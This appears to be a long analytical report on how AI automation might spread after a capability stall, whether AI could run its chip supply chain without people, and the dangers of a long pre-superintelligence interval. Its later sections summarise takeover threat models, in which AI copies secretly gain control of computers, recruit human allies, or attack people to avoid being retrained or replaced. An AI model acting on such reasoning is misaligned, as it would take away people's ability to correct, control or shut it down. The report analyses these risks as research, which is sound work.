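Conversely, machines could spread after the models stopped improving. Suppose that from tomorrow no developer could train a model better than today's best, but companies could still buy, run and adapt the existing ones. Most companies use only part of what these models can do, so automation could continue for years.

### What would still improve

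The cost of running AI models would keep falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests from April 2024 to late 2025. Among the best-value models, this cost fell five- to tenfold a year. The researchers attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Epoch AI had found that the price per token fell 9- to 900-fold a year, but newer models often use more tokens to answer the same question.

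A stall would probably slow this decline in running costs, because better algorithms also come from research. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, expects a model with a trillion weights to cost over 90% less to run in 2030 than in 2025, or about 37% less each year. If only the chips improved, and they did 40% more work per dollar each year, the cost would fall by 81% in five years.

Customers would notice these savings more than they do now. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices for cheap models halved about every 13 months, while prices for the most advanced models showed no clear trend. Customers have spent much of the savings on larger models that reason for longer. If they had no better model to upgrade to, they would pay less for the same work.

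Lower costs can also make a fixed model more capable by allowing it more attempts at each problem, if software can check its answers. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of five would have an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. This could help with computer code or delivery schedules, but not with a hose repair that may fail three months later.

Companies would also get better at using the models. Anthropic's shop agent made fewer losses partly because developers required it to check prices before it answered customers. OpenAI sends engineers to work with farmers and with customers including the tractor maker John Deere on tools such as personalised pesticide advice, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Robot makers could retrain a copy of a model on recordings from one warehouse, so the robots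 there would improve even if the best general models did not.

Regulators would have more evidence too. At its present pace, Waymo would drive another billion miles in five years. Human drivers would cause about 12 deaths over that distance at the average American rate, which is enough to tell whether the software greatly reduces fatal crashes. That could persuade regulators to allow driverless vehicles in more places.

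Jobs that need abilities no existing model has would stay with people. Retraining on local data might teach a robot to handle a new kind of parcel, but it probably wouldn't teach one to diagnose and repair every machine in a mine. Companies could buy more robots and organise them better, but they would eventually run out of work that the robots could do.

### How fast companies replace their machines

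Companies rarely scrap a machine that still works. If equipment lasts *L* years, they replace 1/*L* of it each year. If automated machines make up a share *a* of the replacements, the automated share after *t* years is

automated share = *at*/*L*.

With *L* = 15, *a* = 0.6 and *t* = 5, this is 20%. After 15 years, companies have replaced all the old machines and the automated share levels off at 60%. If some machines are already automated at the start, the formula applies to the others.

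Companies can automate faster by converting machines they already own, as the Roy Hill mine did with its 78 haul trucks. If they convert an extra 2% of the fleet each year, choosing machines with years of life left, this adds 10 percentage points to the automated share in five years. Falling costs can raise *a* by making automation profitable at smaller sites. They can also reduce *L* if the savings justify scrapping a working machine early.

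| Assumptions | Automated after 5 years | Automated after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15-year life, 60% of replacements automated | 20% | 40% |
| Same, but *a* rises from 60% to 80% over the first five years | 23% | 50% |
| 60% of replacements automated, plus conversions of 2% a year | 30% | 60% |
| Rising *a* and conversions together | 33% | 70% |
| 10-year life, 60% of replacements automated | 30% | 60% |

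These are shares of machines, not of work hours. In the earlier haulage example, converting all the trucks saved 45% of a firm's hours, so converting a fifth of them would save 9%.

The formula works best for equipment such as trucks and machine tools. When a robot takes over from a person who picks parcels by hand, the company doesn't have to wait for an old machine to wear out. The pace then depends on the robot's price and how many robots factories can build. Growing industries can also automate faster, because they can buy automated machines for their new sites.

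### Electric motors in factories

American factories took decades to switch from steam to electricity. They probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, by Atack and Bateman, shows that motors provided about 5% of factories' horsepower in 1899, 25% in 1909, 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929. Even in the fastest decade, the share rose by only 3 percentage points a year, compared with 4 in the first row of the table above.

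Steam engines in factories drove long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many factories replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, in some cases until the 1960s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that replacing a factory that was still serviceable wasn't profitable.

The largest gains came when companies gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Manufacturing output relative to labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Cheaper electricity and a sharp rise in wages also encouraged the change.

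Companies that put robots into buildings designed for people may be at a similar stage to factories that installed electric motors but kept their old drive shafts. They could gain a lot by redesigning the buildings, even with the same robots. But electricity generation improved throughout the transition, so this precedent doesn't show how far a technology spreads after it stops improving.

### Adoption after earlier busts

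British railways kept expanding after their share prices collapsed. The shares fell 64% from the summer of 1845 to the end of 1849, according to Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012). Yet the railways in service grew from 2,536 miles in 1845 to 6,890 in 1851, as companies finished lines they had planned during the boom. By the early 1850s new investment had almost stopped. It recovered in the 1860s, when companies built in a few years about half of the mileage that Britain added between 1860 and 1914, according to *Railway mania of the 1860s*.

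Optical fibre took longer to come into use. In 2001 the investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that only 3% of available US capacity carried traffic, according to Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001). Four years after the crash, 85% to 95% of the fibre from the 1990s was still unused, Fortune (2025) reports. Connecting customers was often too expensive. In Seattle, running fibre a few hundred feet from the street to a building could cost $200,000, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). By 2006 companies had bought some of the unused fibre cheaply and were putting it into service, according to Techdirt's *Expensive Dark Fiber Becoming Cheap Lit Fiber* (2006).

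AI companies' equipment may not last long enough for such a recovery. Railway track and fibre remained useful for decades, but an AI chip may stay profitable for only two to five years because newer chips outperform it, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. A slump could extend that period by delaying newer chips. Someone who bought old chips cheaply could keep running them as long as they earned more than they cost in electricity and upkeep.

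Expert systems are a closer precedent because they were also AI software. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert Systems*, followed up by telephone on systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, while most had fallen into disuse. This was usually because users did not accept the system, its developers left or the company's priorities changed, rather than because of technical or economic failure.

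Companies also introduced new expert systems after the crash. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 in use, and 97% of the papers had been published since 1986. But companies are more likely to publicise their successes, and a survey of British organisations in *The use of expert systems in business transformation* found very little use of the technology. A frozen language model could likewise remain useful in some companies while others abandoned it because they lacked the staff to maintain it.

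### The argument for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades even if the models keep improving quickly. Second Thoughts describes the four stages in their account: researchers invent methods, developers turn them into products, people and firms start using the products, and organisations, laws and customs change to suit them. Each stage has its own obstacles, and later stages provide feedback that the earlier ones need. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a stall in research would at first make little difference to how fast companies automate.

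Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish access to AI from serious use of it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Institutions can delay change for much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the cost.

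Critics reply that AI may spread faster than earlier technologies because it can adapt to a job, whereas electric motors required companies to reorganise their factories. Second Thoughts adds that companies willing to take risks could outcompete cautious ones, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. Scott Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about self-improving AI. They reply that a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system, but concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

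If the models stopped improving, that objection would no longer apply, so the case for slow adoption is stronger after a stall than before one. The argument from flexibility would still apply, but mainly to office work. For example, Anthropic's number of large customers has grown far faster than factories' use of motors did. But language models don't shorten the working life of a haul truck, and manufacturers still have to build each robot.

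### Models that outlive their developers

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computers can download and run these "open-weight" models. Gundlach and colleagues note that these models appear to trail the best ones by only a few months. Downloaded copies would still work if the developer went bankrupt. If the developer of a closed model went bankrupt, someone would probably buy the weights, but customers could lose access in the meantime.

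A robot controlled by a model on the supplier's servers stops working when the supplier shuts those servers down. If the owner has downloaded the model and can run it locally, the robot can continue, though someone must still fix security flaws and replace broken parts.

Downloadable models would also limit price rises after a slump. Any data centre can offer the same model, so Gundlach and colleagues expect providers to charge little more than the hardware costs. They found that prices fell slightly faster with closed models included, perhaps because of competition between developers. If some of those developers failed, the survivors might raise prices, but customers could switch to an open model that was good enough for the job.

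### A slump would also hurt robot makers

Downloadable models would be of little use in mines and factories if nobody could afford the machines. Telecoms equipment makers suffered when network companies cut investment. US spending on telecoms equipment grew by 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, then fell by 24% in 2001, according to The Seattle Times. Revenue at Ciena, which made equipment for fibre networks, fell from $1.6 billion to $300 million, Fortune reports.

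Robot makers could lose customers and investors at the same time. Suppose companies save money by keeping their machines for 20 years instead of 15, and only 30% of the replacements are automated because some suppliers have closed and loans are expensive. After five years, 7.5% of machines would be automated instead of 20%. Established manufacturers such as Komatsu would be more likely to survive than companies that depend on investors, so automation might continue in mines while humanoid robots almost disappeared from factories.

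### Two meanings of "before a winter"

The amount of automation that AI achieves "before a winter" can mean either what companies have installed when funding falls or what existing systems could do if companies kept installing them. In the first replacement example, if a winter came after five years, 20% of machines would be automated, but existing technology could automate 60%.

For cognitive work, the gap could be even larger. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that in late 2025 models could do about 65% of tasks well enough for someone to use the result without edits, according to Fortune (2026). In September 2025, nearly 10% of US businesses used AI, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts tasks and the other counts businesses, but they suggest that companies weren't using much of what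 AI could do.

How much companies can automate also depends on the quality of work they need. In the same MIT study, the models never had more than a 50% chance of producing superior work, regardless of the task's length. Adequate work may be enough for a warehouse's product descriptions, but not for repairs to the brakes of a mine's trucks.

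## Whether AI systems could run their own supply chain without people

If everyone stopped work tomorrow, every automated mine, factory and robotaxi described so far would soon stop too. Nobody would mend the haul trucks or clean the cars' sensors, and the data centres that run the models would shut down once the power grid failed. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone, meaning AI systems that could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

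### Cotra's milestone

To pass this test, AI systems would need robots to repair the power stations, cables and buildings that keep their chips running. They could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, make wafers and chips, and build more data centres and power stations. They would need substitutes as good deposits ran out, and Cotra expects that sustained growth would eventually require new science.

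Cotra prefers this milestone to "AGI" because people use that term for very different things. On the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, she described a panel on which roughly seven in ten people expected AI to be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Eight in ten also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she questioned some of them, they fell back on a vaguer meaning of AGI.

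Cotra's milestone depends on what companies have installed as well as on what the models can do. If people still built all the power stations, AI would probably not have reached the milestone, even if it knew how to build them. Cotra doubts that this would cause a long delay, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate within a couple of years of being able to. The milestone also matters for conflict between AI and people, since AI that wiped out humanity before reaching it would soon shut down as well.

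At the start of 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She expects AI that outperforms the best human experts at every remote job in the early 2030s. Such AI could use human workers to build robots, and within only another year or two those robots might be able to make its chips and gather the raw materials.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds for a sector. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce anything at all without people, parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Self-sufficient AI needs something close to adequacy in every part of the chain, and enough output to replace what wears out.

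The share of a sector's work that is automated doesn't measure whether the sector could run without people. A mine might need only 1% of the human labor it uses today and still stop within weeks without it, if that 1% includes replacing burst hoses.

### The debate with Timothy B. Lee

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects self-sufficient AI to take far longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, he gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10% to 20% chance that it would never arrive.

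Lee's first reason is that simpler robots have spread slowly. Six years earlier he had seen Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunches at four miles an hour, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon, perhaps because of repair costs and low margins. Once a humanoid prototype has all the necessary abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or more affordable robots. Cotra thinks a lack of intelligence was the main obstacle for self-driving cars and now is for humanoids. If so, better AI could make good use of robots that factories already build.

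Lee doubts that robot bodies are good enough, especially the hands. Cotra considers this unsettled and wants to know whether someone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, or whether nobody knows how.

Durability may be a harder problem. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Cotra suggests that if the output of good robots began to double every year, forecasters should extrapolate the trend, as they can for solar panels. Lee replies that such trends are a better guide to cost than to reliability. Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, he says, but it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

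Frequent breakdowns matter less if robots can do the repairs. If a robot breaks once a week and another robot needs ten hours to fix it, repairs take up about 6% of the hours in a week, compared with 60% if each repair takes 100 hours. A fleet with spare parts could therefore keep working despite frequent breakdowns, but repair is one of the tasks robots currently do worst.

Lee also expects specialised machines to remain cheaper than humanoids. A simple robot can do 90% of a task if a person sets a box of parts beside it, so companies have little reason to automate the rest. Cotra points out that developers first automated chess and arithmetic with specialised programs, and later automated coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time by training on a broad range of material. She expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining physical tasks in a similar way.

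Much of the knowledge needed may be unwritten. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of specialists know details such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this work because automating it is profitable. AI might also learn well enough to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments, even if it did the work badly at first.

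Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee doesn't dispute this. She suggests that with millions of robots, the number could fall to thousands. Lee thinks it would stay far higher because the work is spread across so many places. If a metal comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't.

Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if humanoids became cheap, numerous and easy to repair. Recent growth in shipments is only weak evidence that this is happening, since many buyers want the robots for research or training data.

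### From quartz to a working chip

Cotra would like someone to map what people and robots do at each step of AI production. The mapping project Globaia divides the AI supply chain into 109 stages. A single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply at 32 of them. The map covers suppliers but not labour, and company reports give only partial figures on labour.

**Quartz and metals.** To make silicon for chips, a furnace turns quartz into crude silicon, which chemical plants then purify. Wafer makers melt the purified silicon in crucibles made of exceptionally pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Chips also contain copper, tungsten and other metals. Driverless trucks can haul the ore, but people still do most of the other work in mines.

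**Wafers.** A machine dips a small crystal into molten silicon and slowly pulls it out, growing a much larger crystal. Other machines slice this crystal into wafers and polish them. The process is highly automated, but few companies can do it well enough. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, lists five major suppliers of raw wafers.

**Lithography machines** use light to print circuits on the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which the most advanced chips require. Each costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo. Two German companies, Carl Zeiss SMT and Trumpf, make components for them that no other company can make, according to *The Machine Behind AI*.

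ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees. The company sold 300 new lithography machines of all kinds that year, so it had nearly 150 employees, including researchers and service staff, for each machine sold. Such low volumes give little reason to automate assembly, so assembly may be one of the last steps to still need people.

**Fabrication.** At TSMC's Arizona site, about 700 sealed pods carry wafers between machines on overhead tracks. Around 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff work there, according to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026). Worldwide, TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, about half of them professionals and 28% technicians. In 2025, its revenue grew by 32%, its professional staff by 10% and its technician staff by 2%. Revenue also depends on prices, but these figures fit Lee's guess that most routine work in chip factories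 is already automated.

TSMC's records partly support both sides of the argument about unwritten knowledge. Its staff registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and the company could train AI on whatever they wrote down. But TSMC bases its training programme on the assumption that 70% of learning comes from experience and only 10% from formal teaching. Its overseas factories now run at high volume, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, so the knowledge can be transferred to new sites, though experienced staff moved there too.

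Lee asked whether automating these factories would be very profitable if it saved only wages. Automation could be worth much more if a lack of staff prevents companies from building new factories. Manufacturing Today's *The US chip boom has a 157,000-worker problem* reports such a shortage in the United States.

**Packaging** connects the processor to stacks of fast memory. Only three companies make the memory, and all depend on TSMC's packaging and on a film from one supplier, Ajinomoto, according to *The Machine Behind AI*. TSMC is extending automated wafer transport to its packaging plants. It also plans a training base for packaging engineers, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year*.

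**Power and transport.** Power stations run largely automatically, but people build them, replace transformers and repair power lines. New grid connections can take four to ten years, although part of that delay is administrative and would disappear without people. Finished chips are light enough to send by air, but ore, steel and transformers travel on trucks, trains and ships, most of which still have drivers or crews.

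Every step of the supply chain needs repair work. Service and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. Its support engineers use AI to help diagnose machines, but they still do the physical repairs.

Because the stages depend on each other, small doubts about each one add up. If each of Globaia's 109 stages had an independent 99% chance of running without people by some date, the chance that all of them could run that way would be 0.99¹⁰⁹, or about 33%. At 95% per stage, it would be about 0.4%.

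The stages aren't really independent, however. A robot that could repair unfamiliar machines would remove the same obstacle at dozens of stages, as Cotra expects. AI systems could also skip some of the hardest stages by making older kinds of chip that don't need extreme ultraviolet light, but they could then run fewer copies of themselves.

### People working under AI direction

AI could manage the supply chain long before robots can do all the physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, describes how industry might expand rapidly in three stages. In the first, AI directs people who do the physical work. In the second, robots run factories and build more robots without people. The third depends on nanotechnology, microscopic machines that can build larger things.

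Workers under AI direction would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise each of them in real time. A former accountant could install a pump while AI watched through her headset and told her which bolt to tighten next. AI would also plan the work of whole factories and industries. AI direction requires no new robots, so it could begin soon after AI can do most office work.

Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold, by multiplying three gains and rounding down from 12.

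| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Office workers move into physical jobs |

These gains probably overlap, because the best firms may already have better workers. They may also have better machines, which AI advice can't supply. Doubling the workforce with the same equipment would add only 52% to output if output rises with labour to the power of 0.6, in line with labour's share of income. Combined with a 1.5-fold gain from better workers and a twofold gain from better management, that would raise output about 4.5-fold. Mines whose trucks already run day and night would gain less.

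AI that directs workers replaces their skill, but people still have to do the physical work. Lee thinks AI could run a society this way at least a decade before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

### How fast robots could multiply

Once robots can do all physical work, including building more robots, their number could grow without more workers. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Forethought estimates that self-replicating robots would initially double in about a year, although its appendix concludes that doubling would take "a few years".

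One of its calculations starts from US manufacturing, which used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value in 2022. If factories turned all of that value into new buildings and equipment, they would double their stock in 5.4/2.6 = 2.1 years. Forethought thinks that AI management could make this two to four times faster. But many factories make food or medicines and couldn't easily switch to making machinery, and the calculation leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories.

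The other calculation divides a robot's cost by the value of its work. A $100,000 humanoid that works around the clock and does the work of six people, each earning $40,000 a year, would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one to two years to allow for building new factories, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace the paid office work that goes into making a robot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar method and gets less than six months. These estimates are based on today's wages, which would probably fall as robots multiplied.

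Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, instead calculates how fast all the necessary industries could expand together. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In an economy with only one product, the fastest possible growth rate would be

growth = (1 − *a*)/*k* − *d*,

where *a* is the share of output used up in production, *k* is the capital needed for each unit of yearly output, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. If *a* is 0.5, *k* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.07, growth is 64% a year, and output doubles in about 13 months. With the real tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year. In *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, a more technical version of the analysis, making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens this to just over two years.

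Today's economy couldn't start at that pace because it makes too little machinery. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lowers the estimate of the eventual doubling time to between four and eight months by allowing for better use of existing production methods.

All these calculations assume that machines can already do every necessary task, so they provide evidence about how fast self-sufficient AI could grow but not about when it will exist.

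*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots people could build before then. Factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The current supply of reducers, precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would be enough for about 500,000 a year. If robots became capable of most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think output could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. If factories made 7.5 million a year and each robot lasted four years, the stock would level off at 30 million, roughly the size of the human workforce that Cotra thinks AI depends on now. So if robots can do the work, their number need not be the main obstacle in the 2030s.

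Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. If the rate doubles after every three, and the first three take a year each, the stock would double nine times, growing 512-fold, in 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25 years.

For nanotechnology, Forethought relies on comparisons with living things. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that machine populations might eventually double as quickly. Animals show that copying this fast is physically possible, but not how to design a machine that does it.

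### Mines matter more than shops

Self-sufficient AI would need mining, manufacturing, transport, power and construction. It would also need warehouses for spare parts, but not shops. Although retail contributes about five times as much to US GDP as mining, chip production could continue without shops but would eventually stop without ore. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* lists retail, housing and healthcare among the sectors with more buildings and equipment than a rapidly growing machine economy would need.

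A robot that could rebuild an ore crusher would save labour and also make AI less dependent on people. Automating a checkout only saves labour, so progress in automating retail is a poor guide to how close AI is to self-sufficiency.

### Whether it requires superintelligence

Binder assumes AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, with no superintelligence and no new technology. He argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control robots. People already run the whole supply chain with human intelligence, so AI with the same abilities and equally capable bodies should be able to run it too.

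However, rapid industrial growth doesn't require self-sufficiency. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because people could move from the 19 automated tasks to the remaining one. The larger economy would still stop without those workers.

The argument that superintelligence is necessary depends on the tasks that would remain unautomated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's growth model by treating physical tasks separately. If computing power has a limit, people may still have work because some tasks are very expensive to automate. If computing power grows without limit, people remain necessary only if at least one essential physical task can't be automated at any finite cost.

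Human bodies can do every such task, so each is physically possible, but machines made of steel and plastic might not be able to do them all. Lee compares this with flight, where engineers can build an airliner but not a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a real bird. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might become self-sufficient without large numbers of robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks even very capable AI might need decades to develop this technology.

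Cotra's ten-year forecast also assumes that AI becomes much more intelligent. She expects AI to take over AI research first, and the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need. If progress stalled near the present level, companies would have to train robots for each kind of repair separately, and might never recover the cost of training them for the rarest ones. Self-sufficient AI must be able to learn an unfamiliar repair on the job about as well as a good mechanic, which today's robots are far from doing, though it probably doesn't need to be superintelligent.

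## The risks of a long interval before superintelligence

Suppose AI comes to run most mines, factories, freight and shops, then stays below superintelligence for ten or twenty years. People still do difficult repairs and awkward manual jobs, but few work in these sectors or know how to run them. A capability stall could cause such an interval, or governments could impose one. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks that even if AI had stopped improving in mid-2026, over the next 20 years it would have changed the world about as much as the internet did.

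Three imbalances could make this period dangerous. People could come to depend on AI for supplies more than AI depends on people. Criminals and hostile states could use AI to cause harm before anyone has defences in place. And the owners of automated mines and factories could stop needing workers, who would then lose their bargaining power. None of these requires superintelligence, and the last two don't require AI with goals of its own.

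### Who could hold out longer

One way to measure dependence is to compare how long each side could manage without the other. Suppose a city has five days of food and would need three weeks to restart deliveries without AI. If the data centre that directs the deliveries can run for two months without human technicians, the city has to give in first. Today the result would be the opposite, because people can still deliver food without AI, while data centres need people to keep the electricity on.

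A city could protect itself by keeping larger stocks, trucks with steering wheels and people who can drive them. If food and medicine were a tenth of its freight, a tenth of the former drivers might be enough for an emergency. But this reserve would cost money every year, and a haulage firm that paid for it would lose business to one that didn't. The reserve would be useful against ordinary software faults as well as hostile AI, since a fault could stop deliveries just as the breakdown in Wuhan stopped more than 100 robotaxis.

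Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that hostile AI could overpower people without being smarter than them, because there could be so many copies of it. It estimates that the computers used to train the first AI able to do any remote job could then run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The essay assumes, without arguing for it, that the copies would want to defeat humanity and would cooperate to do it.

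People could respond by switching off the servers, but Cold Takes argues that AI systems could first recruit human allies or secretly gain control of computers elsewhere. This would be much harder if they needed people for every physical task. They would need less human help if companies had already put AI in charge of trucks, factories and robots.

### A model of conflict between people and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to work out when people and AI would fight. They divide AI into three levels of power. People can reliably control low-power AI, which in their view includes today's models. High-power AI could reliably overpower humanity. Moderate-power AI has roughly human-level abilities, so either side might win a fight. A long interval before superintelligence would mostly involve moderate-power AI.

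The model assumes that an AI's goals partly conflict with people's and that the AI can anticipate what people will do. An AI has a goal if it acts in ways that tend to bring about a particular result, whether or not it is conscious. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. For the AI, attacking means permanently preventing people from pursuing their own goals.

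| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | People 1,000, AI 1,000 | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People ignore AI** | People 0, AI 5,000 | People 3,000, AI 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is better for people in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, instead of the 3,000 each they would get if both ignored each other.

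People's reason to attack AIs is commercial. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would replace it with one that shares 80%. AI is legally the company's property, so courts and police would support the company. An AI that expects this has a reason to act first. The company gets the whole benefit of replacing the AI, but other people share the danger if the AI retaliates.

The model treats all people as one player and all AI as another, but AI systems might side with their owners against rival companies' systems. The result also depends on the payoffs, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce different games.

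One reason the payoffs could differ is that humans and AI may depend on each other. An AI that defeated humanity but couldn't repair its power stations would gain little, and people who shut down the AI that ran their freight would lose much of what they had won. In the invented example below, peace still gives each side 3,000, but the payoff from attacking an opponent that doesn't attack changes as automation spreads.

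| Stage | Payoff to people if only they attack | Payoff to AI if only it attacks | Is peace stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs people, but people can manage without AI | 5,000 | 500 | No, people gain by shutting AI down |
| Each needs the other | 2,000 | 2,000 | Yes, if each expects the other to keep it |
| People need AI, but AI can manage without people | 2,000 | 5,000 | No, AI gains by attacking |

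Peace is therefore most stable while people and AI depend on each other. A long interval would be safer if automation stopped at that point than if it continued until AI could maintain its own supply chain, which may require superintelligence. Automating mines, factories and freight makes people more dependent on AI and AI less dependent on people. Automating shops makes people more dependent on AI but doesn't make AI less dependent on people, because AI doesn't need shops.

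### Bargaining as the balance shifts

Salib and Goldstein also consider a war that would destroy 20% of the resources in dispute and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 0.5 × 80% = 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would be better off with any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40%.

If AI's chance of winning a war is *p*, it can expect 0.8*p* from fighting, and people can expect 0.8(1 − *p*). Automation would probably raise *p*, because AI would already control more machines and people could no longer threaten to stop working.

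| AI's chance of winning | AI's expected share from war | People's expected share from war | People's share in a deal both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 80% | 64% | 16% | 16–36% |
| 95% | 76% | 4% | 4–24% |

War isn't inevitable as people grow weaker relative to AI, because there is always a deal that both sides would prefer, but that deal gets worse for people. If they expect AI's chance of winning to rise from 50% to more than 75%, they can get more by fighting now than from any later deal the AI would accept. Political scientists call this danger the Thucydides Trap, after the ancient historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

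Economic growth can remove the reason to fight early. If peaceful trade doubled total resources, even 24% of the larger total would equal 48% of today's, more than the 40% people could expect from war now. But people would have to trust the AI to offer them the top of the range rather than the bottom.

To make trade possible, Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems sign contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. They would not give AI a right to copy or improve itself freely. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 exchanges bring each side more than the 5,000 it could gain by attacking. There is some evidence from human societies that trade discourages violence. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today.

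The calculation gives distant exchanges the same value as exchanges now. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange is worth over 0.06% less than the one before, their total value never reaches 5,000. With one exchange a day, that threshold is a fall in value of about 20% a year.

Uncertainty about whether trade will continue has the same effect as discounting. If both sides thought there was a 30% chance each year that superintelligence would arrive and end their trade, future exchanges would not be worth enough to prevent an attack. The payoffs are invented, so the 20% threshold is only illustrative. Still, trade would do more to keep the peace if both sides expected the interval to last.

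### Whether AI would keep hiring people

Trade can continue only if people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might still have something to offer even if AI were better at every task, because of comparative advantage. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500.

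AI can copy itself, so its scarce resource would probably be chips or energy instead of time. The invented example below compares a robot repairing a pump with a person doing the same job. The person's energy use includes food, heating and transport.

| | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4 chip-hours | None |
| Energy | 10 kWh | 50 kWh |
| Cost if chips are scarce ($20 per chip-hour, $0.10 per kWh) | $81 | $5 |
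| Cost if energy is scarce ($0.50 per chip-hour, $2 per kWh) | $22 | $100 |

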